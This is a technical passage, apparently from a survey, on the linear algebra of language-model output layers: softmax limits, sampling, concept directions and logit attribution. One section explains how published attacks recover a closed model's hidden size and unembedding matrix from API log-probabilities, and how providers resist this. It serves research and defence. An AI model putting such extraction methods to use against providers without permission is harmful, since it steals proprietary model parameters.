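Multi-facet softmax gave the correct token about 2.5% more probability than the softmax in the small model and 1.6% more in the medium one. On web text, it gave the small model 15% of the gain from moving to the medium model, with 5% of the additional parameters. It also made the small model 64% slower. About half of the small model's gain came from the nine input vectors, which help even with one softmax. Dividing the vocabulary, the change aimed most directly at the parallelogram, did not help by itself.

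### Do these failures matter in ordinary text?

The clearest evidence comes from sentences that Chang and McCallum built by inserting two words from an analogy into templates where either could come next. In one, a traveller has been to Paris and Germany and prefers one of them. They fine-tuned the small GPT-2 models with the unembedding matrix frozen, then tested them on new word pairs. For diagonal pairs such as king and woman, validation perplexity was 2.30 with the softmax and 1.75 with a mixture of three softmaxes. For pairs along an edge, such as king and queen, it was 2.11 and 1.87. The gap was larger for the diagonal pairs, as the geometry predicts. In the Paris example, the softmax gave Paris a probability of 0.89 and ranked France above Germany, while multi-facet softmax gave Paris 0.54 and Germany 0.39.

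For ordinary text, they looked for contexts in which the several hidden states of multi-facet softmax made a difference. They took the 20 tokens closest to the average of its hidden states and divided their total probability by that of the model's actual top 20. If the ratio was below 0.9, they counted the distribution as having several peaks. On web text, 10% of contexts met this test, and the gain over the softmax was 0.065 nats in those contexts and 0.021 nats in the rest. On Wikipedia, 6% of contexts met it, and the gains were 0.100 and 0.022 nats.

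When these gains are weighted by how often the contexts occur, contexts with several peaks account for about a quarter of the total improvement on web text and a little over a fifth on Wikipedia. The rest came from contexts where one hidden state should have been nearly enough. The share from contexts with several peaks may even be too high, because the test uses the new model's own predictions and so favours contexts where that model uses its extra hidden states. Neither this experiment nor the templates measured how often one hidden state cannot produce the right distribution for ordinary text.

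In *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word*, Chang, Yao and colleagues (2023) proposed a remedy that uses one hidden state to score the words already in the context and another to score the rest. With the nine input vectors, this lowered the small GPT-2's perplexity on Wikipedia from 24.28 to 23.56. A mixture of softmaxes with the same inputs reached 23.82, and the new method was 29% faster than the mixture. A version that also used pointer networks (layers that copy words from the context) repeated names from the context 21% more often than a softmax.

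They also tried the jester sentence on GPT-3.5, a much larger model. It gave "queen" only a small probability but put about 67% on "woman". In another prompt that listed several objects, reordering them could change the most likely next word. The unembedding matrix is the same for either order, so the preference must come from the hidden state, but a limit in the output layer could still prevent an even split.

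## 2023 to 2026: What the rank limit reveals in a model's outputs

From 2023, researchers used the algebra of the output layer to draw conclusions from the distributions a model produces. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) began with a problem in text generation. The softmax gives every token some probability, so sampling strictly from the model's distribution sometimes picks a token that makes no sense. The usual remedy is threshold sampling, which discards every token whose probability is below some threshold and samples from the rest.

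To explain why this works, they assumed that the model never gives a token less than exp(−δ) times its true probability. Write P for the model's probabilities and P* for the true ones. Any excess on token i must be missing from the other tokens, so

P(i) − P*(i) = Σ_{k≠i} [P*(k) − P(k)] ≤ (1 − exp(−δ)) Σ_{k≠i} P*(k) ≤ 1 − exp(−δ)

A token to which the model gives more than 1 − exp(−δ) therefore has a positive true probability, and a threshold at that level removes every impossible token. The assumption is very strong at the thresholds people use. With a threshold of 0.0009, which worked best for two of the GPT-2 models in the paper's tests, the guarantee holds only if the model never understates any token's probability by more than 0.09%.

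### Basis-aware sampling

Finlayson and colleagues used the unembedding matrix W to discard bad tokens while keeping good ones that are less likely, which no probability threshold can do. If a model minimises its loss in a context, its distribution P and the true distribution P* have the same average unembedding vector, so WᵀP = WᵀP*. For each token, their method looks for a distribution that has this average and gives the token probability zero. If none exists, the token's true probability must be positive, so the method keeps it.

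In the four-token model with h = (1, 0.5), king has probability 0.53, queen and man 0.20 each, and woman 0.07. Every distribution with the same average vector adds some number t to the probabilities of king and woman and subtracts it from those of queen and man. King's probability can range from 0.46 to 0.73, so king must be possible, but each of the other three reaches zero for some t. The method accepts more tokens when combined with the assumption about δ. If no true probability exceeds 1.9 times the model's, woman can rise only to 0.14, which leaves queen and man above 0.13. The method then rejects only woman, which can still have zero probability.

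The method can reject a token that is more likely than one it keeps. Finlayson and colleagues give an example with d = 1 and three tokens, whose unembedding vectors are the single numbers 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29 and whose probabilities are 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. Under the same limit of 1.9, the true probabilities could be 0, 0.70 and 0.30, so the method rejects the first token. It keeps the third because the third could have zero probability only if the first had a probability of 0.78, above its maximum of 0.63. In GPT-2 XL, after "Taylor", the method rejected the fragment "Sw" but kept "Hanson", which was less likely. "Sw" probably scored as it did because its vector is similar to that of "Swift".

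Each test is a linear program, which took about a minute on the best commercial solver when it used the whole of W. Replacing the several hundred columns of W with their 20 most important combinations cut the time to about a second. This drops constraints, which makes it easier to find a distribution that excludes a token, so the faster test can reject extra tokens but never accepts one that the full test rejects.

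In the experiment, GPT-2 continued 5,000 passages of web text. The results were scored with MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human ones; higher scores are better. The comparison method sets its threshold by how spread out the probability distribution is. Both methods rejected the same share of the words in human text. The table shows strict settings, which leave few tokens to choose from.

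| MAUVE | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold sampling | 85.0 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 |
| Basis-aware sampling | 87.8 | 92.2 | 88.4 | 89.6 |

With each threshold method at its best setting, no method won consistently across the four model sizes. Human raters preferred the basis-aware text by 48% to 47% at a strict setting and by 43% to 38% at a looser one. The best evidence that the output layer matters is that MAUVE rose as more columns of W were put back into the linear program. But the theorem assumes that the network finds the best possible hidden state in every context. Where the network fails to do this, the average vectors differ and the method can reject good tokens. For some passages, it accepted no tokens.

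### The hidden size of a secret model

In the same experiments, the rank of GPT-2 XL's log-probability matrix stopped growing at 1,600, the model's hidden size, no matter how many contexts the matrix included. In 2024, two groups independently applied this result to models with secret weights. Companies serve such models through APIs, which accept text and return the model's answer, and some APIs also returned log-probabilities.

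Subtracting the average log-probability over the whole vocabulary from each token's log-probability removes log Z(h):

log P(y) − average = h·(w_y − w̄)

where w̄ is the average unembedding vector. Each output is now a list of V numbers that depends linearly on h. All outputs of one model therefore lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions, although the space has V. Once someone has d linearly independent outputs, every further output is a weighted sum of them, and the rank of the stack stays at d. Rounding errors keep the remaining singular values slightly above zero, so the hidden size shows up as a sudden drop in the singular values.

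Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested this on open models and then, with OpenAI's permission, on closed ones:

| Model | Size found from outputs | Actual hidden size |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 757 | 768 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,599 | 1,600 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| OpenAI ada | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| OpenAI babbage | 2,048 | 2,048 |
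| OpenAI babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1,536 |

OpenAI confirmed the last three. The one clear miss, GPT-2 Small, occurred because that model's outputs really do span only about 757 dimensions. Carlini and colleagues also found the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo, which ChatGPT used at the time. OpenAI confirmed their number but asked them not to publish it.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated the hidden size of the same model. In nearly 6,000 outputs, the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true size was 4,096, because hidden sizes are usually powers of two and faulty outputs can only add dimensions. About 500 corrupted outputs would explain the difference. The upper limit is better supported than the guess, since babbage-002, from the same company, has a hidden size of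 1,536, which is not a power of two. They also inferred from other models of that width that the model has about 7 billion parameters, but this is less certain still. They noted that a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token, could have many more.

The decomposition that gives the rank also gives W, up to an unknown invertible d × d matrix G. The logits alone cannot determine G, because a model with unembedding matrix WG and hidden states G⁻¹h produces the same logits, WG·G⁻¹h = Wh. Carlini and colleagues recovered W up to G for ada and babbage for less than $20. With the best choice of G, the typical error per weight was below 0.0007. They saw no obvious way to extend the method to deeper layers, which are not linear.

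OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response, to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. By September 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave access to log-probabilities, and only for a few models. Carlini and colleagues also showed that a provider could disguise the width by adding small random components to the logits, and they made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024. The span can be misleading even when nobody has altered the logits. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) points out that when a narrow nonlinear layer feeds the output layer, the hidden states lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space it spans.

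### The subspace as a fingerprint

Models with different unembedding matrices W have different output subspaces, which hardly overlap in a space of V dimensions. In 2024 Finlayson and colleagues showed that an output from one training checkpoint of Pythia-70M lay in that checkpoint's subspace, but not in the subspaces of other models or of the checkpoints just before and after it. An outsider could use this to check what a provider is serving. A changed subspace means W has changed. If the outputs change but the subspace doesn't, W is the same, and the provider may have altered a hidden prompt or retrained only some layers. A provider passing off someone else's open model as its own can escape the test by retraining it slightly.

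The subspace is also easy to forge, because anyone who knows it can move another model's outputs into it with a linear map. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, therefore used a stricter constraint, which Carlini and colleagues had described. The final normalisation of a typical model rescales its input to a fixed length, so the hidden states lie on a sphere. Multiplying by W stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipsoid.

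Suppose that every hidden state in the four-token model has length √2. The log-odds of king over queen are a = 2h₂, those of king over man are b = h₁, and h₁² + h₂² = 2. Hence

a²/4 + b² = 2

This is the equation of an ellipse. The model can produce log-odds of a = 2 and b = 1 but not a = 2 and b = 2, although both points lie in its subspace.

Finlayson and colleagues moved outputs from each of Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and gpt-oss into the subspaces of the others, which copies the linear fingerprint. They then measured the distance from these outputs to each model's ellipsoid. The true source's ellipsoid was always the closest, by several orders of magnitude, even when the alternative was Olmo 2 at its second-to-last checkpoint.

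Copying an ellipsoid is much harder than copying a subspace. An ellipsoid in d dimensions has d(d + 3)/2 coefficients, so for d = 4,096 an attacker needs about 8.4 million outputs, compared with about 4,096 for the subspace. Fitting time grows as d⁶ with practical algorithms. Finlayson and colleagues recovered the ellipsoid of a model with d = 64, but extrapolated that doing the same for a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years. At OpenAI's 2025 prices, the outputs alone would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo.

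They suggest that providers could give the ellipsoid to a trusted third party, who could settle disputes over whether a model produced a harmful answer. The third party would need the log-probabilities, which few APIs return, and any change to W or to the outputs erases the signature. The difficulty of forging the signature grows only polynomially with d, so the protection is much weaker than a cryptographic guarantee.

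### Rankings that only one model can produce

An API that returns the ranking of the tokens can reveal which model it runs, even if it withholds their probabilities. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* supports this with a counting argument. The hidden states that give two tokens equal scores form a plane through the origin. The planes for all pairs of tokens divide the space of hidden states into regions, and each region gives one ranking. In two dimensions these planes are lines, and four tokens give six of them, which make 12 regions if no two lines coincide. In the four-token model two pairs of lines coincide, which leaves 8 regions.

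For vectors with no special pattern, the number of regions depends only on V and d. Adding a V-th token adds V − 1 planes, on each of which the new token ties with an old one. The old planes cut each new plane into as many pieces as V − 1 tokens have rankings in d − 1 dimensions, and each piece splits one existing region in two:

Q(V, d) = Q(V − 1, d) + (V − 1) Q(V − 1, d − 1)

With V = 32,000 and d = 400, a model can produce 4.4 × 10^2,608 full rankings of its tokens, out of about 10^130,271 possible orderings. If two models had unrelated unembedding matrices, the chance that one could produce a full ranking from the other would be less than 1 in 10^127,000. Short rankings don't identify a model, since almost every token can rank first in almost every model.

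Real models can be closely related, so the paper includes a test on Pythia-70M, with d = 512 and V = 50,304. For each of 100 rankings from a late checkpoint, a linear program found the smallest k at which another model could not rank the first k tokens in the same order and above all the others. A random matrix failed below k = 100. A sister model trained on slightly different data failed on half the rankings by k = 370. The hardest model to distinguish was the same checkpoint after one more training step, which changed no weight by more than 0.00013. It could match the start of a ranking for more than 512 tokens, but it could not match any of the 100 rankings in full.

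The evidence for a larger model is a single ranking from Olmo 3 8B, which has a hidden size of 4,096. The instruction-tuned version of the model could match the first 2,480 tokens of that ranking, but not the first 2,481.

Constructing a matrix that allows a given set of rankings is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. In a small trial, gradient descent generally failed to fit more than 50 rankings from a random 128 × 64 matrix, and the matrices that did fit could not produce any of 2,000 further rankings.

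Full token rankings still leak information. Tokens whose logits rise and fall together also move up and down the ranking together, so the singular values of a stack of rankings drop after the d-th, as they do for logits. The same decomposition gives a copy of W, but it is too rough to reproduce the rankings. Returning only the top k tokens can avoid this leak. For Pythia-70M, rankings with k from roughly 370 to 16,000 were enough to distinguish the model from its sister model, but they gave no better copy of W than the sister's own matrix. The paper recommends k = d as a cautious limit, although this choice reveals d.

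### Low rank across sequences of tokens

The results so far follow from the shape of W, which limits the prediction of a single token. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, looked for low rank where W does not impose it. Each row of their table is for a "history", text that the model has read. Each column pairs a "future", text that might follow, with a token z. Each entry is the centred log-probability of z after the history followed by the future.

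For a single future, the rank is at most d as before. For n futures, the table is n such blocks side by side. The hidden state after a history and a future can depend on the history differently for each future, so the combined rank could reach n times d. If it stays low, this is because of what the model has learned.

The table covers about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from Wikipedia, with 50 tokens per future. The i-th singular value fell roughly as i^(−α), with α = 0.536 for OLMo 7B and between 0.56 and 0.58 for three models of about a billion parameters. Tables with a sixteenth of the entries gave almost the same curve. Before training, α for the billion-parameter OLMo was 0.374.

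The sum of the squared singular values, Σ i^(−2α), converges only if α is greater than 1/2. In that case a fixed number of directions accounts for any given share of the sum, however large the table grows, whereas below 1/2 the number has to grow with the table. But the measured exponents are so close to 1/2 that the fixed number is enormous. If the fitted curves continued indefinitely, it would take about four million directions at α = 0.573, and tens of trillions at α = 0.536, to cover 90% of the sum excluding the largest singular value. The tables are much closer to low rank than those of an untrained model, but by this measure a table of rank a few thousand would not approximate them closely.

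A prediction test gives more persuasive evidence. If the rows are nearly dependent, a weighted sum of other histories should be able to replace a target history. Golowich and colleagues fitted the weights on many futures, then generated text by applying them to the model's logits after the other histories. The table shows this method's KL divergence from the billion-parameter OLMo given the target history itself, summed over 15 tokens. In the last column, the other histories and the futures used for fitting were shuffled into nonsense.

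| Total KL divergence (nats) | Wikipedia text | Shuffled text |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fitted on many futures | 2.85 | 4.95 |
| Weights fitted on the next token only | 10.79 | 14.41 |
| Earlier training checkpoint, reading the target | 6.46 | 6.55 |
| Same model, context cut to length 5 | 17.77 | 17.56 |

The next-token weights rely only on the structure that W imposes, and they did well on the first token but badly after it. The weights fitted on many futures did better than an earlier checkpoint that could read the target, even with nonsense. However, finding the weights required the model's logits on the target itself. The researchers expect that a different model could supply the weights, because relations between histories partly carry over between models, but they have not tested this.

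They also proved that a model has a rank of at most d for all histories and futures exactly when it is a recurrent network that keeps a state of d numbers, multiplies it by a matrix that depends on the latest token and its position, and applies an ordinary output layer to the result. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn every such network from samples of its text, but one can learn a close approximation if it has access to the logits after any history it chooses.

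## 2023 to 2026: When one direction carries the log-odds of a concept

For a single pair of tokens, a and b, the log-odds are h·(w_a − w_b) in every context, so the difference of the two unembedding vectors is an exact direction for that pair. Many pairs differ in gender, such as king and queen, man and woman, or actor and actress. Each pair has its own difference vector, and the softmax formula does not require these vectors to point the same way.

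If they do point the same way, one direction serves all the pairs. Suppose that w_a − w_b = αu for every pair, where u is a fixed vector and α is a positive number that can vary between pairs. Then

log [P(a)/P(b)] = α (h·u)

and the single number h·u sets the log-odds of every pair, up to the pair's own scale α. The converse also holds. If the log-odds of one pair are always c times those of another, every hidden state is perpendicular to the first difference minus c times the second. When the hidden states span the whole space, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so the two differences must be parallel.

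In the four-token model the two differences are equal as well as parallel, so P(king) × P(woman) = P(queen) × P(man) in every context. Gender and royalty are therefore statistically independent, given that the next word is one of the four. Trager and colleagues proved that if the hidden states span the space, this independence holds in every context exactly when king − queen equals man − woman. If the differences are parallel but unequal in length, the two log-odds rise and fall together at different rates, so learning that the word is royal changes the odds that it is male.

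### Sets of words

Often the question is how likely the next word is to be any male word rather than any female one. For a set A of male words and a set B of female words, Z(h) cancels again:

log [P(A)/P(B)] = log Σ_{a in A} exp(h·w_a) − log Σ_{b in B} exp(h·w_b)

Each term is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, so the difference of two such terms is generally not linear in h. It is linear if we can pair the words so that w_a − w_b is the same vector δ for every pair. Each exp(h·w_a) then equals exp(h·δ) times the matching exp(h·w_b), so exp(h·δ) factors out of the sum and the difference of the two terms is h·δ.

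In the four-token model, king and man contribute exp(h₁ + h₂) + exp(h₂) = exp(h₂) (1 + exp(h₁)). Queen and woman contribute exp(−h₂) (1 + exp(h₁)). The factor 1 + exp(h₁) cancels in the ratio, so the log-odds of the male words over the female words are exactly 2h₂, the same as for king over queen or man over woman.

Now move the vector of woman from (0, −1) to (0, −2). The difference man − woman becomes (0, 3), which is still parallel to king − queen but longer. The factors no longer cancel, and the log-odds of the two sets become

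2h₂ + log [(1 + exp(h₁)) / (exp(h₁) + exp(−h₂))]

| Hidden state | King over queen | Man over woman | Male words over female words |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 1) | 2 | 3 | 2.92 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 3 | 2.38 |
| (3, 1) | 2 | 3 | 2.03 |

The log-odds of each pair are constant down the table because h₂ is. The log-odds of the sets change with h₁, even though h₁ has nothing to do with gender. The odds of the sets are an average of the odds of the pairs, weighted by how the probability of the female words divides between queen and woman. A large h₁ makes the royal words more likely, so the average moves towards the king–queen pair. One direction can therefore carry the log-odds of each pair if the differences are parallel, but the log-odds of whole sets are exactly linear only if the differences are equal.

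### Twenty-seven concepts in LLaMA-2

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, turned the parallel-difference condition into a definition. They treat a concept as any property of the output that can change while everything else stays the same, such as its language or the gender of the person it describes. A concept has a direction in the unembedding space if the differences between the unembedding vectors in each of its word pairs are all positive multiples of one vector.

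Researchers usually find a concept direction by fitting a linear probe, a simple classifier, to hidden states from texts with and without the concept. The probe also picks up anything that correlates with the concept in its training data. If the French texts were mostly about men, a probe for French would partly detect whether a text is about men. Directions from word pairs avoid this problem as long as the two words in each pair differ only in the concept.

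Park and colleagues tested the definition on LLaMA-2-7B, which has 32,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096. They collected 641 word pairs for 27 concepts, mostly from an existing set of analogy questions, with some pairs from ChatGPT-4. Examples include:

| Concept | Example | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Noun to plural | album, albums | 63 |
| Verb to past tense | accept, accepted | 47 |
| English to French | April, avril | 46 |
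| Thing to colour | ant, black | 21 |
| Country to capital | Austria, Vienna | 15 |
| Thing to part | bus, seats | 13 |
| Male to female | actor, actress | 11 |
| Pronoun to possessive | he, his | 4 |

In real models the differences are at best roughly parallel, so Park and colleagues used a statistical test. For each pair, they averaged the differences of all the other pairs for the same concept and measured how far the held-out pair's difference extended along this average. They compared the results with 100,000 random word pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the held-out pairs extended much further along the average than the random pairs did. They found no direction for the remaining concept, "thing to part".

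The test shows that the differences share a component, which is weaker than showing that they are parallel. In 4,096 dimensions the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016, so a difference vector can align with the average difference clearly more than random ones do and still point mostly in other directions. Comparing against random word pairs also makes the test easy to pass. The average difference for country to capital is the average capital vector minus the average country vector. If capitals lie close together and countries lie close together, the difference between Vienna and Austria has a component along this average, but so does the difference between Vienna and Peru. Shuffling the pairs within a concept would leave the average unchanged. A shuffled control would show how much of the result depends on correct pairing, as Linzen's controls did for the analogy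 test.

In a separate test, Park and colleagues computed the hidden state h for random passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia and multiplied each by the French-to-Spanish direction, which they had built from word pairs alone. The products were mostly negative for French passages and positive for Spanish ones, as the log-odds formula predicts. The male-to-female direction did not separate the two languages. This test is better evidence that the French-to-Spanish direction is useful, because the passages were ordinary text and not translations of each other.

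### Angles between concepts

A model's probabilities do not determine the angle between two concept directions. As in the attacks on secret models, replacing W with WG and h with G⁻¹h, for any invertible matrix G, leaves every logit unchanged, but perpendicular vectors generally do not stay perpendicular. The change does keep parallel vectors parallel, so whether the parallel-difference condition holds depends only on the model's behaviour.

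Park and colleagues therefore chose a way of measuring angles in which concepts that can vary freely, such as gender and language, are perpendicular. They assumed that, for a token picked at random from the vocabulary, knowing its value for one such concept says nothing about its value for another. This narrows the choice to a family of inner products, from which they picked

⟨x, y⟩ = x · Cov(w)⁻¹ y

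where Cov(w) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. Under this inner product, most pairs of the 27 concepts came out nearly perpendicular, and the exceptions were mainly related concepts, such as different verb forms. The ordinary inner product also made most unrelated concepts nearly perpendicular in LLaMA-2, though clearly less well, and it failed in Gemma-2B.

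The near-perpendicular angles are weak evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that they appear practically everywhere, even where they should not. Lee and colleagues make the same point in their survey. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are close to perpendicular, and rescaling by the covariance can make them more so. This objection does not apply to the comparison of word pairs with random pairs, because the surprising result there was alignment.

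### Why training might produce parallel differences

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, asked why training should produce this structure. They describe each token by a list of m yes-or-no concepts, with a different combination for every token. "King" might be royal, human and male. A context fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender.

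Their first theorem concerns a concept such as gender and all the contexts that leave it open. It assumes that in each of these contexts, and for every pair of tokens that differ only in gender, the model gives the same log-odds κ, which equal the overall log-odds of the concept. So for the pairs king–queen and man–woman,

h·(w_king − w_queen) = κ = h·(w_man − w_woman)

Subtracting one side from the other shows that the two difference vectors differ only by a vector perpendicular to every gender-neutral hidden state h. After projection onto the space that these hidden states span, all the difference vectors for the concept are parallel, and the proof shows that they are equal.

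The assumption holds if all concepts are independent in the training data and the model has learned the correct probabilities. Real concepts are not independent. For example, a gender-neutral sentence about a president and one about a nurse give different odds of "he" over "she". Jiang and colleagues also consider dependent concepts. If a concept depends directly on n others, and each context fixes those n, the projected differences lie in a space of at most 2ⁿ dimensions, which is a single direction for n = 0 and up to eight dimensions for n = 3.

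The assumption is also stronger than the conclusion needs. The same subtraction works if the log-odds vary from context to context, as long as they are equal for the two pairs within each context. This is the independence condition of Trager and colleagues, which is necessary and sufficient. If the log-odds equal one constant κ in all contexts, the direction carries no information about the context within the projected space. Gender changes the prediction only in contexts that determine the gender, and the projection leaves these out because the correct log-odds there are infinite.

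Jiang and colleagues' second argument deals with these contexts. Suppose that one context settles that the next word is male and another that it is female. The correct probability of the wrong word is zero, which a softmax can only approach, so training keeps increasing the log-odds. For a pair with difference v, the relevant part of the loss is

exp(−v·h_male) + exp(v·h_female)

If the two hidden states are fixed, this is a classification problem in which v must separate two points. Gradient descent on such a loss is known to make v keep growing while its direction converges to that of the maximum-margin separator. This direction depends only on the two hidden states, so the differences of all the pairs end up pointing the same way. For example, with hidden states (1, 1) and (1, −1), the direction is (0, 1), where the first coordinate is zero because the two contexts share it.

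Gradient descent could make the differences parallel even when the log-odds of different pairs do not match. If the hidden states are also trained, and all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, the difference between the two hidden states also ends up pointing in that direction. Both theorems describe a small part of the real training problem after unlimited training. A real network computes its hidden states for all contexts with shared weights and must fit many finite log-odds at once.

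Simulations suggest that the effect also occurs outside these special cases. Jiang and colleagues generated data from random networks of three to seven dependent concepts and trained models with as many dimensions as concepts. Different token pairs for the same concept had nearly parallel unembedding differences, with an average cosine between 0.97 and 1.00. Unlike natural languages, these artificial vocabularies contained a token for every combination of concepts. The researchers also compared LLaMA-2-7B's hidden states for the same sentences in two languages. The French–Spanish difference was closest to the unembedding differences for similar token concepts, but the cosines were much lower than in the simulations.

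If two models give identical probabilities in every context and their vectors span the space, their unembedding differences are equal up to an invertible linear map, so the models share the same parallel differences. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, examined models whose probabilities are only close. The KL divergence between two models can be tiny while their hidden states are far from any linear map of each other, because large differences in the logits of very unlikely tokens hardly affect the divergence. They proved that the squared distance between the logits is at most 4 (log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence, where τ is a lower limit on every probability. Since τ cannot exceed 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size, this factor is at least 13.8 million for 32,000 tokens, so the bound is useless in practice.

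Their experiments with image models support this. When a student model learned to imitate a teacher by minimising KL divergence, attributes that a linear classifier could read from the teacher were no longer linearly separable in the student. They remained separable in a student that matched the teacher's logits. A good fit to the next-token distribution therefore does not guarantee any particular set of concept directions.

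### Dividing a logit difference among a model's components

The log-odds of two tokens are linear in h, and h is almost a sum. In a transformer, every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The total at the end is

x = e + Σ_i a_i + Σ_l m_l

where e is the embedding of the input token, each a_i is the output of one attention head (a unit that copies information from earlier positions), and each m_l is the output of one feedforward layer. The final normalisation divides x by its size ρ and multiplies each entry by a fixed gain. If v is the difference of the two unembedding vectors after including the gain, then

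log [P(y)/P(y')] = (v·e + Σ_i v·a_i + Σ_l v·m_l) / ρ

Each component therefore has a definite share of the log-odds. Calculating these shares is called direct logit attribution.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences in which two people, such as Mary and John, go somewhere together and one then gives something to the other. Each sentence stops after "to", and the right answer is the name that has appeared only once. Over 100,000 such sentences, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and it was higher in 99.3% of them. The right name's average probability was only 49%, because many other words can follow "to". The logit difference compares only the two names, so those other words don't affect it.

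To find the responsible heads, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on a similar sentence with three unrelated names. They let the change reach the logits without passing through other heads. Only a few of the model's 144 heads had a large effect. Three of them, in the tenth and eleventh layers, raised the logit difference by copying the right name. Their attention to a name had a correlation above 0.81 with the inner product of the head's output and that name's unembedding vector. Two other heads, in the last two layers, lowered the logit of whatever name they attended to, possibly to avoid large losses when the model is wrong.

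The whole mechanism involved 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues disabled the three name-copying heads, other heads that had contributed little took over the copying. Disabling a component can therefore lower the log-odds by less than the component's share of them.

Another reason is the final normalisation, whose scale ρ depends on all the components together. Suppose that, in the four-token model, the first component writes (0, 2) and the second writes (4, 0), so that x = (4, 2), and that the normalisation divides x by its root mean square, ρ = 3.16. Then h = (1.26, 0.63), and the log-odds of king over queen are 1.26. The formula assigns all of this to the first component and nothing to the second, but the second reduces the log-odds by more than half. Without it, x = (0, 2), ρ falls to 1.41, and the log-odds rise to 2.83.

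Wang and colleagues noted that their inner products ignored this scaling, but found that approximate corrections gave similar results. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) follows the usual practice of keeping ρ at its value in the full model. The shares then add up to the actual log-odds but do not predict the effect of removing a component.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work without any normalisation layers. This raised the loss of GPT-2 XL by only 0.03, and direct logit attribution gives the exact direct effect of each component in the resulting models.

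The calculation still leaves out effects that pass through later layers. A later head can amplify or cancel what an earlier one wrote, and a later feedforward layer can turn a vector with no direct effect on the answer into one with a large effect. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) considers these omissions more serious errors than the scaling, which is about the same for all heads at a given position and so hardly changes their order.

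Even the direct shares are often spread widely. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which divides the margin between two answer labels in this way, 14 heads of a Qwen model accounted for half of the heads' direct effect, and 46 accounted for 80%. A small share can also be the sum of large contributions that mostly cancel. In an example from *Sparse Readout Prism*, the final layer contributed only 0.7 to a logit difference, because features related to checking and verifying contributed 3.5 and others, including features for "assume" and similar verbs, offset most of it.

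### Token frequency in the unembedding vectors

A difference between two unembedding vectors also reflects how common the two tokens are. Averaging the log-probability of token y over many contexts gives

average of log P(y) = w_y·h̄ − average of log Z(h)

where h̄ is the average hidden state. The second term is the same for all tokens, so how likely a token is on average depends on how far its vector extends along h̄. Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, used this to approximate the logarithm of a token's average probability. A linear function of the unembedding vectors accounted for 86% to 89% of the variation in GPT-2, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-2.8B and GPT-J. By changing a token's vector along this direction, they could raise or lower its average probability by a factor of up to 20 with little effect on other tokens. The vectors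 acquire this information very early in training.

This limits how parallel the differences can be. If king − queen and man − woman are exactly parallel, and the model has no biases, then any context that makes king and queen equally likely must also make man and woman equally likely. Real pairs are unlikely to obey such a rule, because the words differ in how common they are for reasons unrelated to gender. A more realistic formula adds a constant c to the log-odds of each pair:

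log [P(a)/P(b)] = α (h·u) + c

A model without biases can produce the constant if h has a component that is nearly the same in all contexts, as h̄ suggests. Each pair's difference vector then needs its own component along h̄, so the differences are no longer parallel, although h·u still tracks the concept. Word frequency can also make unrelated concepts look related. In LLaMA-2, the direction from common to rare synonyms, such as "bad" to "terrible", had large ordinary inner products with the directions of many other concepts. With the covariance-based inner product, these values were much smaller.

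### Words and concepts without a vector of their own

The method needs words that are single tokens. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the word has no unembedding vector, and Park and colleagues had to leave it out. Its log-probability is

log P(princess) = h·w_prin − log Z(h) + h'·w_cess − log Z(h')

where h' is the hidden state after "prin". In the log-odds of "princess" against a single token such as "king", Z(h) cancels but Z(h') does not. The last two terms make up the log-probability of "cess" after "prin", which is not a linear function of either hidden state.

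Even tokens that are whole words can add noise to the English-to-French direction. The French words "bas" and "est" are also the first tokens of English words such as "basalt" and "estuary", so each token's vector has to represent both uses. Filtering the word list cannot remove this noise.

Some concepts have no word pairs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives truthfulness as an example, since no two tokens differ only in whether they are true. It also points out that one pair can fit several concepts. King and queen differ both in gender and as chess pieces.

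### Earlier layers

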